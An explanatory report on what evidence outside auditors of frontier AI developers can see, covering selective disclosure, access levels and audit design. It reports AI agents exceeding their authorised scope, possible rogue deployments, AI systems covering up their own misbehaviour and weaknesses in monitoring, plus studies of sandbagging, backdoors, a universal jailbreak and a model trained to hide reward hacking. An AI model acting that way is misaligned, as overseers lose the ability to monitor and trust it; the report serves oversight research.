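# Access to exculpatory and incriminating evidence in external audits of frontier AI

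## What is an external audit of frontier AI, and what counts as evidence for or against a developer?

In an external audit of frontier AI, people outside a company check whether its claims about the safety of its most advanced AI are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best in the world. A developer is a company that trains such a model. The best-known developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An auditor is an outside person or organization that carries out such an audit, though companies often call auditors evaluators or assessors.

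*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes how American carmakers verify their own fuel economy figures and the Environmental Protection Agency audits them. The agency can test a car directly. But much of the evidence that would confirm or refute a claim about frontier AI is in the developer's logs and documents, or known only to its staff, and an auditor sees it only if the developer allows it.

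### Who does the auditing

Some auditors are non-profits, such as METR, which studies whether AI systems could escape human control, and SecureBio, which works on biosecurity. Others are businesses, such as Accenture, a consultancy, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government institutes that test models before release. A developer may use several auditors at once. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named both government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models.

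The independence of these bodies depends partly on their financial ties to developers. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it access to their models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

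Scholars do not agree on what to call such arrangements. Cen and Alur call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it and "third-party" if it does not. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) reserve "external oversight" for people with no employment or contractual tie to the company. Accenture does not meet that definition, and METR arguably does not either, because it signs non-disclosure agreements. Auditors usually have to sign some contract to see anything confidential. The contract can also determine whether they may publish freely. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes its findings, but METR does not.

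### Testing a model and auditing a company

Much of outsiders' work for developers has been model testing. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering). OpenAI also sent updated written answers to a questionnaire, and its communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Tests like these can show that a model would do something forbidden if it had the opportunity, but not whether copies of it had already done so while working inside the company in the previous months.

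OpenAI's definitions of third-party assessment focus on the model. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence to the company's claims about capabilities and safeguards. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses much the same definition.

An audit of a company covers more than its models. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists five objects of audit: the model's behaviour and inner workings, the design of training, the decision to deploy, security, and governance. The main attempt so far to examine several companies in this way is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how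 they used and monitored AI in-house. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very robust. Testing the models alone could not support that conclusion, because it depends on what the companies' monitoring would have caught.

Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from a part "abstraction error". For example, a model may pass every test while its developer gives it too many permissions or ignores the warnings it produces. They want audits to cover the organisation, at one of four proposed levels of assurance, by verifying the developer's claims and comparing its practices with outside standards. The question of evidence is most pressing when auditors verify claims.

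### Evidence for and against a claim

Exculpatory evidence supports the developer's claim that a system or practice is safe, while incriminating evidence undermines it. Both terms come from criminal law, where prosecutors must disclose certain evidence that helps the defence, but in an audit they concern whether a claim is true, not whether anyone is guilty. For example, an AI system that opens a file it was not authorised to open may break no law, but the incident is incriminating evidence if the developer said this never happened.

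Suppose a developer states that no AI agent acted outside its authorised scope last quarter. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running commands or editing code. Its authorised scope is the set of systems, data and actions its task allows.

The example is invented, but developers now make similar claims. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including one under which Apollo Research is to assess the claim that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For this and three related claims, Apollo is to see monitoring systems and flagged behaviours as well as models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges that the breach of the AI platform Hugging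 Face by OpenAI's agents was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The authorised-scope claim is broader than a denial of subversion or of rogue deployments, because an agent can exceed its scope by mistake, in full view of the person who set it to work.

An auditor checking the claim that no AI agent acted outside its authorised scope would first have to establish what the claim means. The auditor would need to know whether it covers agents in training runs or those that contractors operate, and whether an attempt that a security barrier blocked counts as acting. The auditor would also need to know whether someone wrote down the authorised scope before the agent started or a manager approved its actions afterwards. A developer can make the claim true by choosing its definitions, so the instructions and permissions in force at the time are themselves evidence.

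The claim is also a universal negative (that no violation occurred), so one confirmed violation refutes it, while clean records can only make it more probable. How much more probable depends on how likely the records were to show a violation if there had been one.

| Item | When it supports the claim | When it undermines the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activity logs | The logs captured every action of every agent, and agents could not alter them | Days are missing, or an agent had permission to delete entries |
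| Monitor coverage figures | The monitor watched nearly all sessions, including those of the most privileged agents | The unwatched remainder is where agents had the widest permissions |
| Dismissed alerts | A reviewer gave a reason for each dismissal, and the reasons hold up | Someone closed hundreds in a minute, or the same alert keeps coming back |
| Incident tickets | An investigation found that the agent had permission after all | A ticket records an agent in a system that its task did not cover |
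| Staff messages | A manager approved the unusual action before it happened | An engineer tells a colleague to ignore an agent that "got into billing again" |

An incident ticket can be evidence both for and against a developer. It refutes the claim that no agent strayed, but it supports the claim that the developer notices when one does.

The alert log is the clearest example of how the strength of evidence depends on context. A monitor is software, sometimes another AI model, that reads what agents do and raises an alert when something looks wrong. If the monitor watched 90% of agent sessions in a quarter and catches 80% of the violations in the sessions it watches, it had a 72% chance of flagging any given violation and a 28% chance of missing it. Ignoring false alarms, an empty log is then about 3.6 times as likely in a quarter without a violation as in a quarter with one (1 divided by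 0.28). That is real support for the developer, though not overwhelming. With coverage of 50%, the ratio drops to about 1.7. With the monitor switched off, the ratio is exactly 1 and the empty log gives the developer no support, because it would be empty whatever the agents did.

The same log can count against the developer if it lacks the usual false alarms. A monitor that watches thousands of sessions will normally raise some. If it raised two hundred last spring and none this summer, it most likely stopped working or somebody cleared the log, and the auditor then has reason to doubt the developer's other records too.

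AI agents could also remove evidence that an auditor needs. In an October 2026 post, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that developers should protect their monitoring tools as they would any critical security system. Monitoring can also fail without such tampering. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, and a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, found "a number". Neither exercise measured how often real agents had evaded monitoring. Still, given these vulnerabilities, an auditor should not accept a developer's estimate of its detection rate without checking it, since that rate matters as much as coverage in the arithmetic above.

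How much evidence an audit needs depends on what the auditor presumes. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compare its starting assumption, the null hypothesis, with a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the auditor presumes that the authorised-scope claim is true, it must find a violation, and a developer that hands over very little will pass. If it presumes that the claim is false, the developer must produce coverage records and working logs, and gaps in them count against the developer. The auditor must also set a threshold, which fixes how often it will wrongly reject its starting assumption. That error means faulting a developer whose agents stayed within their authorised scope under the first presumption, or clearing one whose agents exceeded it under the second.

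### Kinds of access

An auditor's access determines which of these items it can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing, and adds its own term, "outside-the-box". Black-box access lets the auditor only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets it examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the values the model computes while it runs). Grey-box access gives a partial view of the model's internals, such as the raw chain of thought that METR read for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, logs, internal test results, documents and staff.

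NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, points out that the right kind of access depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to learn whether a program gives discriminatory answers, but they are nearly useless for checking the authorised-scope claim. An auditor with black-box access could put the agent in a tempting situation and see whether it exceeds its scope, and white-box access might help explain why it did, but both concern what the model tends to do. The record of what it did last quarter is in the logs, tickets and messages, which an auditor can see only with outside-the-box access.

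### Three instruments

An audit mandate is a law or contract that requires an audit and sets its questions. A disclosure duty requires the developer to hand over relevant evidence without being asked. An access right lets the auditor demand or look up evidence of its own choosing. Each is weak without the others. For the authorised-scope claim, the mandate would require an audit every quarter, the duty would make the developer report the agent that got into the billing system, and the right would let the auditor pull a week of logs that nobody had prepared for it.

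New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias before first use and every year after that, and to publish a summary. The requirements that Cen and Alur list for the law specify what the auditor must test and when, but they don't include a power for the auditor to choose which records it examines. Without that power, an auditor can calculate correctly from the data it receives and never learn that some records are missing.

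Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, is an example of a disclosure duty on its own. It required developers of certain large models to share test results with the federal government, as Casper and colleagues note. Such a duty covers only the tests that the developer ran, leaving out any that it never thought of or preferred not to run. It also doesn't allow an official who doubts a result to inspect the raw records.

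Frontier auditors have mostly relied on developers' permission for access. The pilot behind the *Frontier Risk Report* gave outside evaluators more access to the four participating companies than earlier evaluations had. But no mandate required the companies to finish, and METR had to let any company withdraw without readers knowing, at any point before that company approved the use of its non-public information. The White House accord of September 2026, in which the leading developers committed to independent external auditors, is also voluntary, as Tom's Guide noted.

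An auditor may also have enough access to find a flaw but not enough to check whether it has been fixed. AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses them across the board. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers working for it had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly. AISI had found the incriminating evidence itself, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's word for the exculpatory evidence that the fix worked.

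## Why is evidence chosen by the developer a poor basis for judgement?

An auditor who receives only genuine test results can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer picked those results because they were favourable. A clean result's value as evidence therefore depends on how it reached the auditor.

### Twenty tests

Suppose a model is either safe or dangerous. A safe model fails any given test with probability 2%, and a dangerous one with probability 20%. The developer has run 20 tests, and for either kind of model the results are independent of one another. Before seeing any results, the auditor assigns a prior probability of 50% to the model being safe. The auditor knows all these figures, which are invented for this example.

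Under Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies its starting odds that the model is safe by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the model is safe divided by its probability if the model is dangerous. Since the starting odds are 1 to 1, the new odds equal the likelihood ratio r, and the probability that the model is safe is r/(r + 1).

Suppose the auditor picks ten of the twenty results at random, and all ten are clean. A safe model passes ten tests in a row with probability 0.98^10, or 0.817, and a dangerous one with probability 0.80^10, or 0.107. Ten clean results are therefore 7.6 times as likely from a safe model. Starting from even odds, the probability that the model is safe is 7.6/8.6, or 88%.

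Now suppose the auditor asks for ten results and the developer, which has seen all twenty, hands over ten clean ones. The auditor has to consider how likely each kind of model was to produce at least ten clean results. A dangerous model passes 16 of 20 tests on average, and it passes at least ten with probability 0.9994. For a safe model the probability is 1 to many decimal places. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 1.0006, so the auditor's probability that the model is dangerous stays at 50%. The auditor has learned only that the model passed at least half of its tests, as nearly every model of either kind would.

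If the auditor sees all twenty results and every one is clean, the probability of that outcome is 0.98^20, or 0.668, for a safe model and 0.80^20, or 0.0115, for an unsafe one. The ratio is 58, and the model is 98% likely to be safe.

| What the auditor sees | Probability if safe | Probability if dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results drawn by lot, all clean | 0.817 | 0.107 | 7.6 | 88% |
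| Ten results the developer chose for being clean | 1.000 | 0.9994 | 1.0006 | 50% |
| All twenty results, all clean | 0.668 | 0.0115 | 58 | 98% |

An auditor that mistook the developer's ten results for a random draw would be 88% confident when it should be 50% confident. The mistake also invalidates the error rates in Cen and Alur's hypothesis-test approach. Suppose the auditor clears any model with ten clean results out of ten. It will wrongly clear 11% of dangerous models if it draws the results at random, but more than 99.9% if the developer picks them.

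The exact figures depend on the assumptions. An auditor that started at 20% would reach 66% after ten random clean results and 94% after twenty, but would stay at 20% after ten chosen by the developer. Whether the tests are independent probably matters more in practice. If the twenty tests were nearly identical, twenty clean results would be little more informative than one, which has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The auditor also may not know how many tests there were. If it guessed that the developer was equally likely to have run ten or twenty, ten clean results chosen by the developer would bring it to about 62%.

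Repeating failed tests has much the same effect as choosing which tests to report. If a dangerous model fails 20% of attempts, and the developer runs only ten tests, repeats each failed one up to twice and reports the last attempt, the model will still produce ten clean results 92% of the time.

Evidence chosen by the developer can mislead even when the developer acts in good faith. An engineer may leave out a failed test because she thinks the test was faulty, and she may be right. But if she looks for faults only in the tests that the model failed, the results she passes on will make the model look better than it is.

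An auditor can avoid this problem for some questions by running its own tests. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for an audit and define it partly by the auditor's freedom to choose its own queries. But the developer still decides which logs, incident tickets and staff messages the auditor gets, unless the auditor has a right to access them.

### Would suspicion be enough?

Economists have a serious objection to the claim that evidence chosen by the developer is a poor basis for judgement. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that a seller who can prove facts about a product will fail to hide the bad ones, because buyers will take silence as bad news. An earlier version of Milgrom's paper (1979) concluded that any product information a salesman withholds is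 unfavourable to the product.

In the case of the twenty tests, a developer whose model passed all of them will show all twenty results, since nothing could make it look better. So the auditor knows that any developer showing fewer had at least one failure. A developer with exactly one failure then does best to show everything too, because otherwise the auditor will group it with developers that did worse. The same then applies to a developer with two failures, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the only developer with nothing to gain from disclosure is the one whose model failed every test.

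On this view, the developer was able to mislead the auditor with ten chosen results only because the auditor asked for ten. A sceptical auditor would ask for twenty and count any missing result as a failure. If the developer then showed 16 clean results and withheld four, the odds would be about 390 to 1 that the model was dangerous. A developer that expected this would hand over everything without being legally required to. If the argument held for frontier AI, scepticism from auditors would make disclosure duties and access rights largely unnecessary.

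The argument that a developer will disclose everything, because an auditor will assume the worst about anything withheld, holds only under certain conditions. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes two of them: laws against fraud must be strong enough to keep sellers' disclosures truthful, and disclosure must cost nothing. The auditor must also know what evidence the developer has, be able to tell good news from bad, and be free to act on its suspicions.

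Truthfulness is the least doubtful of these for frontier AI, because a developer that forged test results could be badly damaged if an employee exposed it. But a truthful developer can still describe a result in a flattering way, and an auditor who sees only the summary may not notice.

Handing over a log may expose trade secrets, users' private data or a method of attack, so a developer can have a good reason to withhold even a result that would have helped it. The auditor therefore cannot treat a refusal as an admission that the result is incriminating. The more often developers have such reasons, the less the auditor can infer from any one refusal.

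Even sceptical readers can hold missing evidence against a developer only if they know it is missing. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, a company could have withdrawn without readers knowing. An auditor that needs the developer's approval to publish may also be unable to tell readers that it asked for a record and did not get it.

The most important condition is that the auditor knows what evidence exists. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a salesman who shows a customer a chart of the lifetime cost of one furnace. The customer knows that the shop has other furnaces and that each has a running cost, so he can ask for the missing figures. An outside auditor has no such overview of a frontier developer's evidence, and may not know which tests the company ran, which it stopped halfway, or how many incident tickets its staff opened last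 quarter.

Suppose, with the same failure rates, that the auditor asks for the result of one particular test and gets no answer. If the auditor knows that the developer ran the test and that disclosing the result would have been no burden, it should infer a failure, and its probability that the model is safe drops from 50% to 9%. If it thinks there is an even chance that nobody ran the test, it should expect silence from the developer of a safe model (51%) nearly as often as from the developer of a dangerous one (60%), and the probability drops only to 46%. A developer with a bad result therefore loses very little by keeping quiet. A developer can also avoid having a result to withhold by not running the test.

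So auditors still need access despite the economists' argument, which suggests that the most useful information for them is a reliable list of what evidence exists. An auditor with such a list can put pressure on a developer even before seeing the items on it. Without the list, the auditor cannot do a completeness check, which tests whether it has received all the relevant evidence.

### Antidepressant trials

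The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a list of this kind for drug trials, because companies must register the trials they intend to use to support an application before they know the results. The list made it possible to compare the full evidence on a group of drugs with the part that reached doctors through journals.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA reviews with published articles for 12 antidepressants that the agency approved between 1987 and 2004. The researchers obtained the reviews of 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients, then searched databases and wrote to the manufacturers to find matching articles. The FDA had judged each trial against the main outcome the company had specified in advance. The researchers classed a trial as questionable if the FDA had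 found it neither positive nor clearly negative.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

According to the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) were positive, while the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. The average effect size, which measures the gap between drug and placebo in standard deviations, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so publication inflated it by about a third. The inflation for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%.

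Missing trials account for only half of the gap between 51% and 94%. Of the 51 trials published in journals, the FDA considered 37 positive, or 73%. Non-publication therefore raised the share from 51% to 73%, and favourable write-ups raised it to 94%. Eleven articles presented a different, positive finding as the main result, and nine of those left out the original main result altogether. An AI auditor that received a report on every test, but only in the developer's own summary, would face the same problem.

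Turner and colleagues could not tell why trials went unpublished. Companies may not have submitted them, or journals may have rejected them. They also found that each of the 12 drugs did better than placebo when they combined all its trials, so selection had exaggerated a real effect rather than created a false one. They counted a trial as unpublished if it appeared only in an article that covered several trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that 23 of the 32 without an article of their own had appeared in pooled articles, and the other nine were wholly unpublished. The pooled articles only partly made up for the missing ones, since they gave individual results on the original question for only 22% of the trials that appeared nowhere else.

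The bias had shrunk by the time Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the 15 trials that were not positive, up from 11% for the older drugs, but six of the 15 were never published. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. In between, leading medical journals had made advance registration a condition of publication, and Congress had required it by law for many trials. The researchers thought these changes had probably played a major part, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may also have contributed.

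A frontier AI auditor that relies on what a developer sends it is more like a reader of medical journals than like the FDA, which received the raw data and knew from the protocols which studies to expect. The comparison is imperfect because journal readers are not auditors and had no power to demand anything.

### Factory inspections

Managers can also select evidence during an audit by deciding which records and people an inspector sees. According to a study cited by Raji and colleagues, failures in labour inspections by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) were partly due to management's screening of information and interviews.

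For *Monitoring the Monitors* (2000), Dara O'Rourke, then an assistant professor at MIT, went with PwC's auditors to a garment factory of 300 workers near Shanghai and another of 60 in Seoul, and compared what he saw with their reports. He also inspected a factory near Jakarta that PwC had already visited. PwC carried out more than 6,000 factory audits in 1999, for clients including Nike, Disney and Walmart.

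At a factory in Seoul, the president wrote down the names of the workers the auditors had picked from the floor, then brought each one to a hallway just outside the main workroom to be interviewed. The workers said the factory did not pay overtime, and the manager admitted that staff sometimes filled in the time cards by hand. PwC still rated the factory "Acceptable" on working hours.

In Shanghai, the auditors chose 25 workers themselves, 15 from the factory floor and ten from the payroll. But they gave the names to the manager, whose staff collected the workers' files. They held the interviews in a manager's office and had the managers type the wage and hour figures into PwC's spreadsheet. O'Rourke looked at the time cards and found one worker with 316.5 hours in April, against a legal maximum of 204. Some cards were almost identical, as if one person had been clocking in for others.

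PwC's Shanghai audit reported 20 cases of overtime violations and 20 of improper overtime pay, so it was not a complete failure, though O'Rourke's summary can give that impression. But it missed the piece-rate system behind these violations, under which some workers probably earned less than the minimum wage even in normal hours. It also found no problem with freedom of association, although management ran the union.

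PwC rejected the criticism. Randy Rankin, who led its factory-monitoring practice, told The Harvard Crimson (2000) that O'Rourke had taken two visits and somehow projected them to 6,000. This is a fair objection to any estimate of how often PwC's audits went wrong. O'Rourke was also a single observer with no comparison group, and he recounts in Dollars & Sense's *Sweatshops 101* that he joined the project at the request of student activists. But PwC had known for months that he was coming and had presumably sent good people, so its ordinary audits are unlikely to have been much better than the ones he observed.

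It is hard to say how much of the failure was due to management's control, because the auditors in Seoul also made mistakes that no manager forced on them. They walked past a cleaning fluid containing benzene, which causes cancer, and later failed to ask a worker who used it what it was. One of them skipped the questions on unions because the factory didn't have one. Better access would not have helped auditors who did not know what to look for, and access to a company's logs will not help an AI auditor that cannot interpret them.

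Management's control made the auditors' findings less reliable in ways that skill could not have fixed. A worker who has just walked to the interview with the president of the company is unlikely to complain. Picking 25 names independently, as the auditors did in Shanghai, doesn't help much if the manager then learns who they are and prepares their files. PwC's habit of asking for time cards at the opening meeting also gave managers time to alter them. Advance notice can make findings less reliable even when nobody falsifies anything. Raji and colleagues mention a study of 205 hospitals in England in which patients found the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods.

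### When the missing evidence would have helped the developer

Auditors may also think a developer's systems are more dangerous than they are if the developer holds back exculpatory evidence because it contains secrets or because lawyers advise against releasing it.

An auditor checking the claim that no agent acted outside its authorised scope might find a ticket about an agent in the billing system. The company may have investigated and found that a manager had approved the access beforehand, but withheld the investigation because its lawyers feared that showing it to an outsider would weaken the company's position in a lawsuit. The auditor would then probably record a violation that did not happen.

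The twenty tests show roughly how large this error can be. Suppose the model passed 19 and failed one. With all twenty results, the ratio is 4.7 in favour of safety and the auditor is 83% confident that the model is safe. Now suppose the developer withholds ten of the passes because they come from tests of dangerous biological knowledge, and the answers are themselves hazardous. The auditor sees nine passes and one failure. If it ignores the missing ten, the ratio falls to 0.62 and its confidence to 38%. If it follows the economists' advice and counts all ten as failures, it will be almost certain that the model is dangerous.

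When a developer hides incriminating evidence, the public may bear the risk of a dangerous model. When auditors don't see exculpatory evidence, the developer suffers first, through a delayed release or a damaged reputation. Users also lose if a useful and safe model comes late, and repeated false alarms could make companies less willing to volunteer for audits.

A developer can correct an audit error that hurts it, because it knows that the helpful evidence exists and has every reason to look for a way to show it. Nobody outside the company has both the knowledge and the motive to correct an error in the developer's favour. In a voluntary audit, overlooking incriminating evidence is therefore probably a greater danger than overlooking exculpatory evidence. The difference is smaller for a company in a lawsuit, whose lawyers may prefer a poor audit report to the release of an internal investigation.

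## How much access to the model itself does an auditor need?

Even when an auditor runs its own tests, the developer decides how the auditor may use the model and whether it may inspect the model's internals. Auditors tend to ask for more access than developers want to give. Developers are reluctant partly because deeper access could leak trade secrets or help an attacker.

### The dispute over black-box access

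Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had received little else until then. The main objection is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and a model can pass every test they think of and still contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. A developer that knows the tests in advance can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only the final output also can't study the model separately from the filters around it.

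Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, comparing it with three things a developer might offer instead: the training data, the training procedure, and the model's "skeleton", meaning its architecture without the trained weights. Two models with the same training data can behave differently, so an auditor who finds prejudice in the data does not know whether the model has picked it up. An auditor who gets a prejudiced answer from the model knows the model produced it. Black-box tests also work before release and on hypothetical cases, and an auditor can reuse them after the developer changes the architecture.

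The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful. They differ over how much access beyond queries an auditor should normally get. Cen and Alur want the auditor to work out statistically what further evidence a particular question needs, and they think access to the entire training pipeline is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the audit is meant to be thorough.

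Black-box results match how a system behaves in practice only if the developer returns the model's real answers to the auditor's queries and the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Cen and Alur's claim that the results are sure to match is therefore the weakest part of their case, though they do list manipulation by developers as a problem for future work.

### What deeper access adds

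Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who can only read outputs would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the developer's interface returns log-probabilities for text the auditor supplies, the auditor can calculate the probability of that answer directly. This works only for wordings the auditor has thought of, and a dangerous answer may be worded in thousands of ways. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that log-probabilities also make ordinary test results less noisy. The auditor therefore needs fewer samples.

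An auditor with access to a model's activations can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the model from its internal state, such as whether it is lying. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. To show that it doesn't, black-box tests can only collect examples in which it didn't. If classifiers trained on the activations couldn't tell whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model does not pander, though an auditor would want to be sure the classifiers were good. White-box access can therefore produce exculpatory as well as incriminating evidence.

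White-box access also gives an auditor gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. The auditor can use them to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. According to Casper and colleagues, some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 began as gradient-based attacks on open models.

Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little further. A small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so an auditor who is allowed to fine-tune can find out what the model would do for someone who stole or modified it. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model hides in tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those models.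 Black-box methods failed against models that had learned to imitate a weaker model. Probes did better, but they also flagged harmless quirks, such as a habit of using double negatives. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it also improved some of the honest models, and the second team still misjudged most of the models.

Developers can also supply a version of the model without safeguards. If the ordinary model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the auditor can't tell whether it has the knowledge. Testing a version that was not trained to refuse will usually show whether it does. The auditor needs the ordinary version too, because testing only the unrestricted one would make the released product look more dangerous than it is.

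### Varying access, data and computing power together

An auditor without deeper access might be able to compensate by sending more queries or using more computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured when this works.

The researchers used a probe in place of a human auditor. They trained it on examples with known answers and scored it on examples it had not seen. They varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters it had, which was their measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or log-probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the activations of the model's hidden layers, one at a time, from the output back towards the input. The researchers trained the probe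 64 times for every combination of access, queries and parameters, and drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits. Each curve shows, for example, how many extra queries would make up for the loss of one layer, or that no number would.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
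| Detect swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Deeper access |
| Detect lies | 4 open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access to the model by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is to be expected, because estimating an average output requires a larger sample more than access to the model's internals.

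The swapped-response task simulated a dishonest developer who receives one input from the auditor but returns the model's response to another. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose the most similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by the probability that it rated a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

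A probe given only the model's answers scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries, so an auditor with black-box access may have no way of knowing that the answers are not the real ones. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retained details of the input that later layers had lost. With full access, the score averaged about 0.69 across all the data and probe sizes, including some too small to be of much use. Using more than about 100 queries did not help further.

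For the lie-detection task, the researchers used transcripts in which a language model had been told either to tell the truth or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instructions. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer scored 0.90, slightly worse than one with 100 transcripts and a single layer (0.92). With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, the only model where further layers kept helping.

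More access sometimes made the audit worse. When the researchers tested the same probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one set of transcripts, the models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions. On that set, the score was highest with log-probabilities and fell when the probe had access to hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts, it was close to chance for both Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model that had been told to lie, rather than a model that was lying. This problem would be worse for an auditor of a new frontier model, because nobody could supply labelled examples of the lies the model might tell of its own accord.

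These were small, simulated audits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each and artificial data, and the third used language models' lies from a benchmark. The curves show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect worse results. A cleverer method might do more with the same resources. The experiments also didn't vary access to weights, training data or logs. They are good evidence that the right amount of access depends on the question, but they don't show that one hidden layer is enough to catch a lying model.

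### Searching for a hidden objective

The probes in those experiments had a specific target, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know the objective then searched for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an API did not.

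This result favours deeper access, but it comes from one model, and only one team failed. The successful team that Goyal and colleagues describe also had the training data, which is outside-the-box access, so its success does not show how much the weights contributed.

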